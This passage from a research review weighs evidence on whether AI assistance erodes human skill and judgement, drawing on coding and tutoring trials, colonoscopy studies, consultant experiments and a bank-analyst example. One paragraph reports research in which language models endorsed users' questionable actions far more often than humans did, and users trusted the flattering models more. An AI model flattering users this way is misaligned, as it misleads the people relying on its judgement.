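Results differed widely between users in each trial. At the end of the second fraction trial, Liu and colleagues asked participants who had been given AI how they used it. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, almost the same as the control group. Those who had mainly asked for answers were the only group whose solve rate fell from the easy first problems to the test.

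People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that hints are safe and answers are harmful. The remaining 12%, or 37 people, said they hadn't used it at all, and they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% in the control group, which hadn't used AI either. Avoiding AI can't explain that difference, so the 37 were probably better at fractions, or more interested in them, from the start. The people who asked for answers may also have differed from the others from the start. The groups showed no significant difference on the three problems at the beginning, but problems that easy would hardly separate strong participants from average ones.

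*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, reports that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the AI was taken away. The experiment has a similar limitation, because weaker solvers may have asked more often.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their developers and sorted those who had AI into six patterns of use. The developers without AI averaged 67%.

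| How developers used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
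| Repeatedly had it find or check for faults | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The top score comes from only two people, so the order within the table means little. The difference between the top three patterns and the bottom three is clearer. In all of the top three, developers asked questions aimed at understanding, even when the AI wrote the code. Developers who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it. The slowest group learned least, so taking longer didn't help in itself. But again, nobody assigned developers to these patterns, and someone who wants to understand a library may learn it under almost any conditions.

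The other two trials are consistent with this. In the Middlebury experiment, students who had the AI do the work submitted essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, when they wrote without AI, the advantage was gone. However, this group had only about six students. In the Argentina trial, among people who relied heavily on the AI, those who spent longer than average on the task did much better on the unaided questions than those who hurried, although both groups' replies to the boss were equally good.

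Random assignment gives firmer evidence. The two versions of the Turkish tutor used the same underlying model, and pupils were assigned to them at random, so differences in the pupils' character can't explain why only the plain version did harm. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards using the same AI as a tutor, and unaided scores rose in four of them. In one of the other two, written advice led students to paste in questions less often but didn't improve their exam results. Making people do more of the thinking therefore seems to help, but getting them to type different things into the AI may not be enough to make them do it.

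### What else could explain the disagreement

The table gives the main results as differences, in standard deviations, between people who had access to AI and people who didn't.

| Trial | People | Unaided test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Quiz on a new library, straight away | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 adults | Three new questions, straight away | −0.42 |
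| Liu and colleagues, second fraction trial | 585 adults | Three problems, straight away | −0.20 |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Nearly 1,000 pupils in all | Mathematics exam after practice | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | As above | As above | −0.01 |
| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 adults | Questions on the same case, straight away | +0.17 (less educated), +0.07 (more educated) |
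| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students | Tests on a new topic, straight away and after a week | +0.28, then +0.21 |

Differences in how people used AI account for some of the spread. At Middlebury, 61% of AI users used it purely as a helper, mostly to explain things, while the same share in the fraction trial mainly wanted answers. Having many people who mainly want answers lowers a group's average. But this can't fully explain the spread, because 21 of the 25 developers whose screens Shen and Tamkin could review asked for at least one explanation, and the AI group still learned much less.

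Incentives probably mattered as well. The Middlebury students knew that their main task was to learn, and each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. The developers received a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could. The people solving fractions had no financial reason to try. Someone who will benefit from knowing the material has a reason to do the work without a chatbot, unlike someone who only has to finish the task. Most jobs involve pressure both to learn and to finish, though people usually feel a deadline more easily than the value of learning.

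At Middlebury, both groups spent about 33 of their 35 minutes on the task, and those with AI shifted some of that time from writing to reading and searching. Outside the experiment, people who save time with AI can stop early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary school pupils in which AI users who spent as long on homework as their classmates did as well as them in exams, while the losses were concentrated among those who finished fastest. They warn against concluding from their own trial that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

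The trials also tested different kinds of learning. The students needed to know facts about a topic, and the Argentine participants needed to remember a diagnosis. An AI can supply both, as a textbook can. Solving fractions or finding a fault in code depends more on practice, which participants missed when the AI did the work. The bank analyst could learn what an insurer's reserves are from a good explanation, but she would probably have to examine several insurers herself to spot reserves that were too thin. This distinction would fit most of the results, but none of these trials compared the two kinds of learning directly.

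### Why short trials can't show that experts lose skill

The developers were new to Trio and the students were new to their topics, so those trials can detect a failure to learn new skills but not the loss of existing ones. They are still useful to an employer who is training juniors or moving experienced staff into unfamiliar work, as the bank did when it assigned its analyst to cover insurers. More than half of the developers had been coding for at least seven years, and the experienced ones still learned less with AI than without it. But nobody checked whether the AI group caught up after a few more days with the library, as people at work often can.

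The fraction trials come closer to testing an established skill, but no plausible rate of forgetting would make adults measurably worse at fractions in ten minutes. Even at the 5% a month in the previous section's invented example, a skill would shrink by only about a thousandth of one per cent in that time. The AI group had about ten minutes less practice than the control group, and some of them may have lost the will to try.

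Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for a loss of persistence. One is that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. The other is that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they can. Either effect could build up over years of daily use or wear off within an hour or so. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which, because they tested people straight away, so it would be a mistake to estimate the effect over a career by multiplying the effect of one ten-minute session.

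Tests given later have had mixed results. The Middlebury students kept part of their gain for a week. But in a 120-person trial by André Barcaui, which Fan describes, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. Both trials measured how well people retained new material after a limited period of study, and neither followed people who relied on AI at work for months.

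The tools have also changed since the main trials. The assistants in those trials responded only when asked a question, and some developers spent several minutes writing one, which made them think about the task. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from AI agents that carry out whole tasks with little human involvement. Their prediction is reasonable, but their experiment didn't test it.

Results for novices may not predict even whether experts will get better or worse. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by David Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant and then worked without it. The senior lawyers' unaided work improved, while the junior lawyers' did not. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to recognise what was worth copying in a good draft. If so, experience helps people learn from AI in the short run, but they could still lose skill later if they stop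 drafting altogether.

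## Observational studies over months and years

The senior patent lawyers whose unaided drafting improved had used AI only within an experiment. Researchers have to follow people through their ordinary work to find out whether experts lose skill over months of relying on AI. They have little control over who uses AI or what else changes during that time, so rival explanations matter as much as the results.

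### Polish doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything suspicious. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

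Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In the three months or so before the software arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 patients examined with the software off, or 22.4%. The researchers left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

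The fall is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, which roughly means that a true fall anywhere in that range would fit the data reasonably well. The interval accounts only for chance, not for other possible explanations, such as patients in the second period having fewer adenomas to find.

The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, and the software switched on or off according to the date. Doctors therefore could not save it for difficult patients, which would have made the unaided procedures unrepresentative. This makes the AI days and the non-AI days after installation fairly comparable. But the evidence for deskilling comes from a comparison that was not randomised, between non-AI days after installation and the days before it.

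The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. After adjusting for both, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. They could not fully adjust for why patients had come, because the reason was missing from the records of more than a third of patients in each period. This gap is serious because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists.

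The number of procedures in the study also rose, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including AI days. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the result. However, the first-period counts at the four centres are oddly similar, at 197, 198, 199 and 201 patients, so the total may partly reflect how the researchers collected records, not just how busy the doctors were. The first period also fell mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. The study had no comparison group of similar centres that never installed the software, so it can't show whether detection fell everywhere that winter.

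With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% when it was off and 28.4% before they had any software. Budzyń and colleagues think the AI may have been partly making up for a loss it had caused. They suspect that other trials have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered. But if the second group of patients simply had fewer adenomas, detection would also have been lower both with and without the software.

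Much of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two points instead of six. The women may have had more skill to lose, and their autumn rate may also have been unusually high by chance, since very high rates are often partly luck and tend to drop back. The researchers raise the same possibility for the centres with the highest initial rates, which fell furthest.

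Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did almost half of their procedures without AI in the second period, and three months is a short time to forget a task after 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the software. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when detection software was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software to draw a box may search less actively when it is off. Such a habit might be much quicker to reverse than skill atrophy.

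The consequences for patients are also unclear. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, turned up about as often as before, but they are too rare for that to be very reassuring in a study of this size.

### A Norwegian trial that took the software away

Researchers in Norway tested the same doctors before they had detection software, while they used it and after they stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The team measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which doesn't require laboratory analysis. Yuichi Mori also worked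 on the Polish study.

| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days between AI days |
| Norwegian, experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found that the software raised detection only among the less experienced doctors. Once these doctors stopped using it, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was almost the same as at the start. The experienced doctors hardly changed at any stage. Three of them ended with a higher rate than at the start and three with a lower one. The researchers had expected detection to improve in both groups and the improvement to last.

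The trial does not confirm the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in this group, but a loss of two or three points remains possible.

The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians stopped using AI and did their last set of procedures some months later. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the software is gone, which would make sense if the Polish doctors had slipped into a habit of searching less. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it. Perhaps they paid it little attention, which would have limited any loss of skill. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm,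 so it would have missed a decline in detecting only the smallest growths.

The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. They also gained about a year and a half of experience during the trial, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from the AI. A comparison group that never had the software would have shown how much improvement to expect. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues describe. In that study, unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, and the doctors who had been best at it kept improving.

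### Trainees who learned with AI

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six new endoscopists at a single centre in Poland, three of whom had trained with AI detection software and three without. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training. In their first 1,000 independent colonoscopies, all without AI, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. This result goes against the concern that doctors who learn with detection software might never develop the habit of searching for themselves.

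Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's false alarms may have helped. A trainee who has to check many boxes drawn around harmless folds gets a lot of practice at looking closely. The doctors who had trained with AI also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though inspection time was missing for 38% of patients. The software marked places to look, but the trainees still had to decide what they were seeing, whereas the developers in the previous section who had the assistant write all their code skipped much more of the work.

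The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so its narrow confidence interval (2.9 to 7.6 points) is misleading. Earlier research cited in the study found detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees, so two groups of three could easily differ by five points whatever tools they used. The doctors weren't randomly assigned, their mentors varied, and there is no record of how well they detected adenomas during training. The result is a reason to run a proper trial, but it doesn't show that AI makes better endoscopists.

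### Accountants who lost their software

Some office workers have used older kinds of automation for longer than any of these doctors had used AI. A Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees had relied for over a decade on a specialised program to handle its fixed assets, such as equipment. The program, which was conventional accounting software and not AI, calculated depreciation (the value each asset loses over time) and produced the reports. In 2015 managers replaced it with a general accounting system that did not automate these tasks, so the accountants had to do the calculations themselves, typically in a spreadsheet.

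*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the accountants had lost some of their expertise during the automated years and had to relearn complex manual procedures. They were unsure how to do the work and thought they were likely to make mistakes. Nobody had much reason to notice the loss of expertise while the program was running.

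Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish between knowing what something is and knowing how to do it. An accountant may be able to explain why companies write off old equipment but have forgotten how to enter a write-off correctly. A manager who checks for skill loss by talking to staff could easily miss this.

The evidence for the loss itself is thin. The researchers held 18 interviews with 16 people, some of whom worked for the company that sold the program. In the first 13 interviews, only three people mentioned the discontinued program, and only two of those worked directly on fixed assets. Both were unhappy about the change, and they could have found manual calculations slow and risky without ever having been better at them. Nobody had tested their skills before the program arrived or after it was discontinued. The case shows how a loss of skill could go unnoticed for years, but not how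 large this loss was or how common such losses are.

The same group, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, later published *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study of automation in knowledge work. According to Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact*, the study describes an accounting firm whose employees grew complacent and became worse at assessing an automated system's output. Once the system was gone, they could no longer perform core accounting tasks.

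Earlier research on office software had mixed results. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which auditors who used computerised decision aids for a long time knew less about their field and were worse at applying what they knew. But they also cite a study of company-wide business systems that found no deskilling, and another suggesting that workers replace knowledge of the task with knowledge of the software. That exchange may suit an employer as long as it keeps the same software.

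### Outages as natural experiments

When a company drops a program, it has usually planned the change and staff know in advance. An outage takes the tool away without warning, at a time neither workers nor managers chose, and people have to carry on with their normal work. Researchers can treat an outage as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that does roughly what they would have done in a trial.

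Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used outages in this way in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents. The agents answered questions by text chat for a company that sells business software, and an AI assistant suggested replies that they could use, edit or ignore. Because the company introduced the assistant gradually, the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't have it yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

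When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it remained more productive than they had been before they got it. They kept only part of the gain, but they should have lost all of it if they had merely been copying its replies. Agents who had used the assistant for longer or followed its suggestions more closely kept more of the gain.

The agents who followed the AI most closely kept more, which is surprising because the people in the fraction trial who mainly asked for answers did worst once the AI was gone. The nature of the work may explain the difference. Support agents deal with similar problems repeatedly, so a good reply to one customer is a worked example for the next. They also see within minutes whether the reply helped. An agent can pick up a useful question or a clearer explanation this way.

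Outages have limits as a test of skill. They are usually short, so they show what people can do in the first minutes or hours without AI, not after a month. They may also disrupt other systems or happen when the service is busiest, which would make workers look less capable than they are. And an agent who has improved since getting the AI might have improved more with a human coach. Still, the outages provide evidence from real work that months of using AI can leave some people better at their jobs without it.

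### Thirty months of homework

No study appears to have followed individual users of generative AI for longer than *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026). It covers 30 months of marks, ending in June 2025, for 26,811 secondary-school pupils in a county in central China. A survey that month asked the pupils when they had started using AI, and about 80% had started by then. The researchers measured the change in each user's marks from the month before they started, and compared it with the change over the same months among pupils who never started.

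Six months after they started, users' homework marks were 18% higher and they finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64. But their marks in monthly exams, taken without AI, were 20% lower, a very large drop of 1.4 standard deviations. That figure is so large partly because the researchers averaged each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects, which reduces the differences between pupils. In mathematics alone, the drop was 0.84 standard deviations, still more than in any of the short trials.

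The pupils also took entrance exams for high school or university, which cover several years of material. Those who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the high-school exam and 18% lower on the university exam. Across all users, many of whom had started recently, scores averaged only 7% lower on each exam. This suggests failed skill formation more than skill atrophy. Pupils who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of the material and seem to have kept it, while those who started two years earlier had let AI do much of the work that would have taught it.

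Pupils decided for themselves when to start using AI, so AI may not be the whole cause. A pupil who is losing interest in school might turn to AI and also stop revising. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had nearly identical marks, which moved in parallel until the users started. They also found only five pupils whose marks fell by more than 20% over six months while they were not using AI, so a loss of interest alone rarely causes a drop that large. Marks fell by about 5% among pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week, and by about 30% among those who reported five hours or more.

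These checks make it hard to dismiss the result, but they leave some doubt. Pupils reported their own starting dates, although teachers told them to look up when they had registered. For the entrance exams, the researchers had only one or two results per pupil, so they could not check whether the scores of users and non-users had been following the same trend beforehand.

The size of the loss also needs explaining, because faster homework saved pupils only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues point out that homework is practice, which teaches more than most other ways of studying. Pupils who skip it may understand less in class. Pupils may also have used AI for weekday assignments that the researchers couldn't time.

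Contractor and Reyes cited this study for its finding that AI users who spent as long on homework as their classmates did equally well in exams. Most AI users spent less time, however. Of those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone without it. The harm seems to be shrinking. Five months of AI use lowered pupils' exam marks by about 25% in early 2023 and about 16% by June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers had begun to adapt.

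*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a slightly longer period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it tracks changes across all students rather than among known AI users. American college students using ALEKS, an online mathematics programme, spent 27% less time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems as the comparison. The gap between the two kinds of problem disappeared when students were supervised, so they had probably not just become quicker at mathematics.

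### How much carries over to office work

The bank analyst's job only partly overlaps with each of these tasks. When she checks a company's accounts for a figure that seems wrong, her search resembles an endoscopist's. If an assistant usually highlights such figures, she too might search less carefully on a day without it. But she also has to decide what an odd figure means and whether it should stop a loan, and the colonoscopy studies didn't measure judgements of that kind. The effects of AI can differ even within medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI improved doctors' results in trials of detection, but not in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, where doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. A harm found in detection therefore may not appear in financial analysis.

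The customer-support result is encouraging for the repetitive parts of the analyst's job, such as structuring a report or remembering which questions to ask a retailer, but less so for her judgement about whether a company will repay. A support agent soon learns whether a suggested reply worked. A bad loan may take years to fail, and by then the analyst will hardly remember which draft she accepted, so she has much less chance to learn from the AI's good decisions or notice its poor ones.

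The study of Chinese pupils is most relevant to her when she starts on insurers, or to a graduate who joins the bank with everything still to learn. It is a poor guide to what will happen to the skills she has built over six years of work on retail chains. The Finnish accountants are a closer match there, because they were adults who had stopped practising an office skill. But calculating depreciation means following a procedure, while a credit judgement rarely has one right answer.

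A bank could collect better evidence by testing its analysts before it introduced an AI assistant, then switching the assistant off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did with their software, for reports that had to go out that day. Outages would also provide some evidence if the bank recorded which reports its analysts finished during them, but it would learn less. Unlike a customer in a chat, a credit report can usually wait until the next day, so many analysts would do other work until the assistant came back, and those who carried on would probably be the most confident.

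## Experiments on judgement while the AI is in use

The studies in the last two sections mostly tested what people could do once the AI was gone. But the bank analyst who signed a report with the wrong year's debt figure was still using her assistant and still knew how to read accounts. She judged badly because a plausible answer was already in front of her. Researchers can observe this kind of overreliance in a single sitting because it doesn't depend on losing a skill. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes a 2024 experiment in which some people followed an AI's advice even when it conflicted with the information they had and with their own interests.

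### 758 consultants and a problem GPT-4 got wrong

The best-known experiment of this kind took place at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 consultants, some with GPT-4 and some without. They use "jagged frontier" to describe the uneven limits of what AI can do. The model may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a consultant.

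Some of the consultants worked on 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, such as thinking up a new shoe and planning its launch. According to the 2023 working paper, those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher.

Other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands to back, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers had designed this problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but details in the interviews pointed to a different answer. About 84% of the consultants who worked alone got it right, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 but no training and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

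Tsipursky says AI users were 19 per cent less likely to reach the correct solution. The working paper gives the gap as 19 percentage points, a relative fall of more than a fifth. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so on balance roughly 19 in every 100 consultants got the problem wrong with AI but would have solved it alone, and the training evidently didn't prevent this.

This is good evidence of overreliance, but it comes from a single problem that the researchers chose because it could mislead. It doesn't show how often a firm's staff meet such problems, so it doesn't settle whether consultants are better off with AI overall. As Tsipursky points out, the researchers also didn't look for skill loss. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might well interpret the interviews correctly, in which case the test would need a harder problem.

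### How 244 consultants divided the work

Several of the same researchers studied how consultants used GPT-4 on a similar brand problem. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) analyses nearly 5,000 exchanges between 244 consultants and the model. It sorts the consultants by who chose what needed doing and who worked out how to do it, the consultant or the model.

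| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Who chose what to do | The consultant | The consultant | The AI |
| Who worked out how | Largely the AI | The consultant | The AI |
| Accuracy of the advice | Below the centaurs | Highest | Below the centaurs |
| Persuasiveness of the memo | High | High | Lower |
| Reported effect on expertise | Learned to work with AI and kept professional skills | Deepened professional skills but learned little about AI | Gained neither |

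Cyborgs used the AI at every stage, breaking the problem into parts, questioning the output and adding data. Centaurs used it for selected tasks. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a consultant who asked the AI for the formula for a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators typically pasted all the data into one prompt. About 29 of them (44%) handed in the AI's answer unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits.

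The column on self-automators should worry employers, but the claims about expertise are weaker than those about accuracy. The claims about expertise draw on the recorded chats and follow-up interviews, and the published accounts mention no test of what the consultants could do alone before or afterwards. After a single task, what the researchers call "no skilling" can only mean that self-automators missed a chance to learn, not that they lost skills. The cyborgs' gain is also unclear. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that they added little to their professional knowledge, which is consistent with keeping what they had.

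The evidence on the centaurs' accuracy has a similar weakness. There were only about 34 of them. Like the developers learning Trio, they chose their own way of working, so they may already have been better at the problem. Telling a self-automator to work like a centaur might therefore help less than the table suggests.

Many of the cyborgs asked the model to check its own work, as guides to using AI recommend, and some then accepted a confident-sounding justification of a wrong answer. The bank's analyst would run the same risk if she asked her assistant whether the debt figure was right. Checking the figure in the accounts would take her a minute longer, but it would give her evidence that didn't come from the assistant.

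Over-delegation may be more common in ordinary offices than among the consultants, who were diligent and knew that researchers were watching them. Walsh quotes one of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, as saying that many organisations have far more copying and pasting. Employers may struggle to measure over-delegation, because a cyborg who accepts a draft after an hour of arguing with the AI looks the same in a record of accepted drafts as a self-automator who accepts the first one.

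### Overrating one's assisted work

People check their work when they suspect it might be wrong, so it matters whether they can tell how well they are doing with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies, with 246 and 452 participants, that used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In the first study, people with an AI assistant scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points on average.

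People also overrate themselves without AI, so the assistant may not have caused the whole error. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves most, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. Among people using AI, this pattern was much weaker or disappeared, so better performers no longer judged themselves more accurately.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests that this happens because an AI lets a novice produce work that looks like an expert's, so neither the analyst nor the bank can judge her ability from her 80-point reports. In 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported a similar effect with internet searches, which led people to overestimate how much they knew themselves.

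The mistake can also hide a failure to learn. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that pupils in the Turkish school trial who had practised with the plain chatbot did worse in the later exam without recognising it. So if the analyst's bank asked its staff whether AI had weakened their skills, a "no" would be poor evidence that it hadn't.

An agreeable assistant might make overconfidence worse. Riva and colleagues cite research in which language models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than humans did, including questionable actions, and participants trusted the more flattering models more. But in another experiment they cite, with 1,500 participants and 30 economic decisions, a model that tended to agree with its users still made them more accurate on the decisions that had a right answer. People found the model less useful when it was made more flattering.

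### Four weeks of checking news with a chatbot

Most of these experiments lasted one session, but *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 American and British adults for a month, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of any mistakes, and judged the same items again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

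The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Participants who were initially wrong about an item changed their minds in 81% of conversations. But on the new items that followed, participants' accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of that drop came from mistaking fake items for real news. Accuracy on real items did not improve, which suggests that participants had not simply become more willing to call everything real.

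Accuracy fell less when measured at the start of each session, before participants had talked to the chatbot that day. In week four it was 6.8 points below the first session, a difference that could easily be chance. Rani and colleagues think that short-term dependence or tiredness caused at least part of the larger fall, and that people partly recovered between sessions. The Polish endoscopists may similarly have searched less actively on days without their software. The start-of-session results are weak evidence for the Rani team's broader warning that AI may degrade people's long-term ability to spot fakes.

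No group went without the chatbot, so boredom with the study or harder items in later sessions could also explain the fall. Another 38 people had dropped out or failed attention checks. The researchers had already removed the six news items that their chatbot got wrong, so it was right about everything participants discussed with it. Trusting it was sensible, and the study can't show whether they would have caught its errors.

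A common suggestion is to have people examine the evidence and commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Trattner reports a trial of this with 552 American adults checking health claims. Those who saw the AI's answer first got 88.6% of claims right with its help, then 69.2% of the next few without it. Those who saw the evidence first got 92.1% and then 64.3%. The claims without AI always came last, so tiredness may account for some of each drop.

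About a week later, 474 of the participants, including a third group who had practised without AI, judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI verdict. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group and may have done slightly worse. The result was too imprecise to show that the two methods were equally good, but it does not support the idea that judging first builds lasting skill.

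### Catching the AI's errors

To learn whether people catch an AI's errors, researchers need to score how often people agree with the AI when it is right separately from how often they recover when it is wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this in an experiment with LSAT questions. Someone who accepts every AI answer would score 100% on agreement and 0% on recovery. If the AI were right nine times in ten, that person would still be 90% accurate and look like a careful worker.

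Bad advice from an AI can leave people worse off than no advice. Trattner cites a 2024 study by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues in which fact-checks from an imperfect language model could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Adding explanations to the advice does not reliably help. Rani and colleagues note that explanations sometimes make people defer more, because a reasoned answer looks more authoritative.

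Adding friction has worked better. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment with "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept a recommendation. These reduced overreliance, although people liked them less. The experiment tested decisions made with the AI at hand, so its result doesn't conflict with the health-claim trial, which found no lasting benefit from a related idea. A bank that wants fewer wrong figures in its reports could reasonably use such features even if its analysts learn nothing from them.

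### How better models change the problem

Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are probably harder to find. An older model might have made up a company's revenue, while a newer one may get every figure right and misjudge only whether a one-off property sale should count as profit. The analyst has to think through the accounts herself to catch that error.

Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers behind the consultant study, had earlier tested the idea that a better AI can lead to worse joint results because people make less effort. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, he hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none, according to a popular account by Ethan Mollick quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*. Mollick adds that the recruiters with the high-quality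 AI became "less skilled in their own judgment". Testing that claim would require taking the AI away, because carelessness while using it would produce the same bad decisions.

The recruiters' result doesn't always hold. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people alone did better than the AI alone, which will be true of fewer tasks as models improve.

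People can also change correct answers to wrong ones, which the earlier arithmetic of undetected errors left out. Suppose the assistant gets 90 of 100 figures right, and the analyst corrects six of the ten errors but spoils one correct figure. The report then has 95 correct figures, five more than without her checking. A new version of the assistant gets 98 right. She corrects one of the two errors and again spoils one correct figure, so the report still has 98 correct figures. The bank's report is more accurate than before, but her checking no longer adds to its accuracy.

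The bank might still want her to check, because one error about a borrower's debts can cost more than dozens of trivial ones. But it would do better to direct her to the figures that could change the loan decision than to ask her to reread everything. It would also need to know whether she judges those figures better than the assistant does, which varies a lot between people. Riva and colleagues describe an evaluation of AI agents on professional tasks in which workers in the top quarter for skill beat the agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, and those in the bottom quarter in 27%. The gap is partly a result of the method, since the researchers estimated skill from the same results. The less skilled workers also came to trust the agents more after using them, so they may become the least likely to look for an agent's errors, which they are also the least able to catch.

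## What workers and managers report

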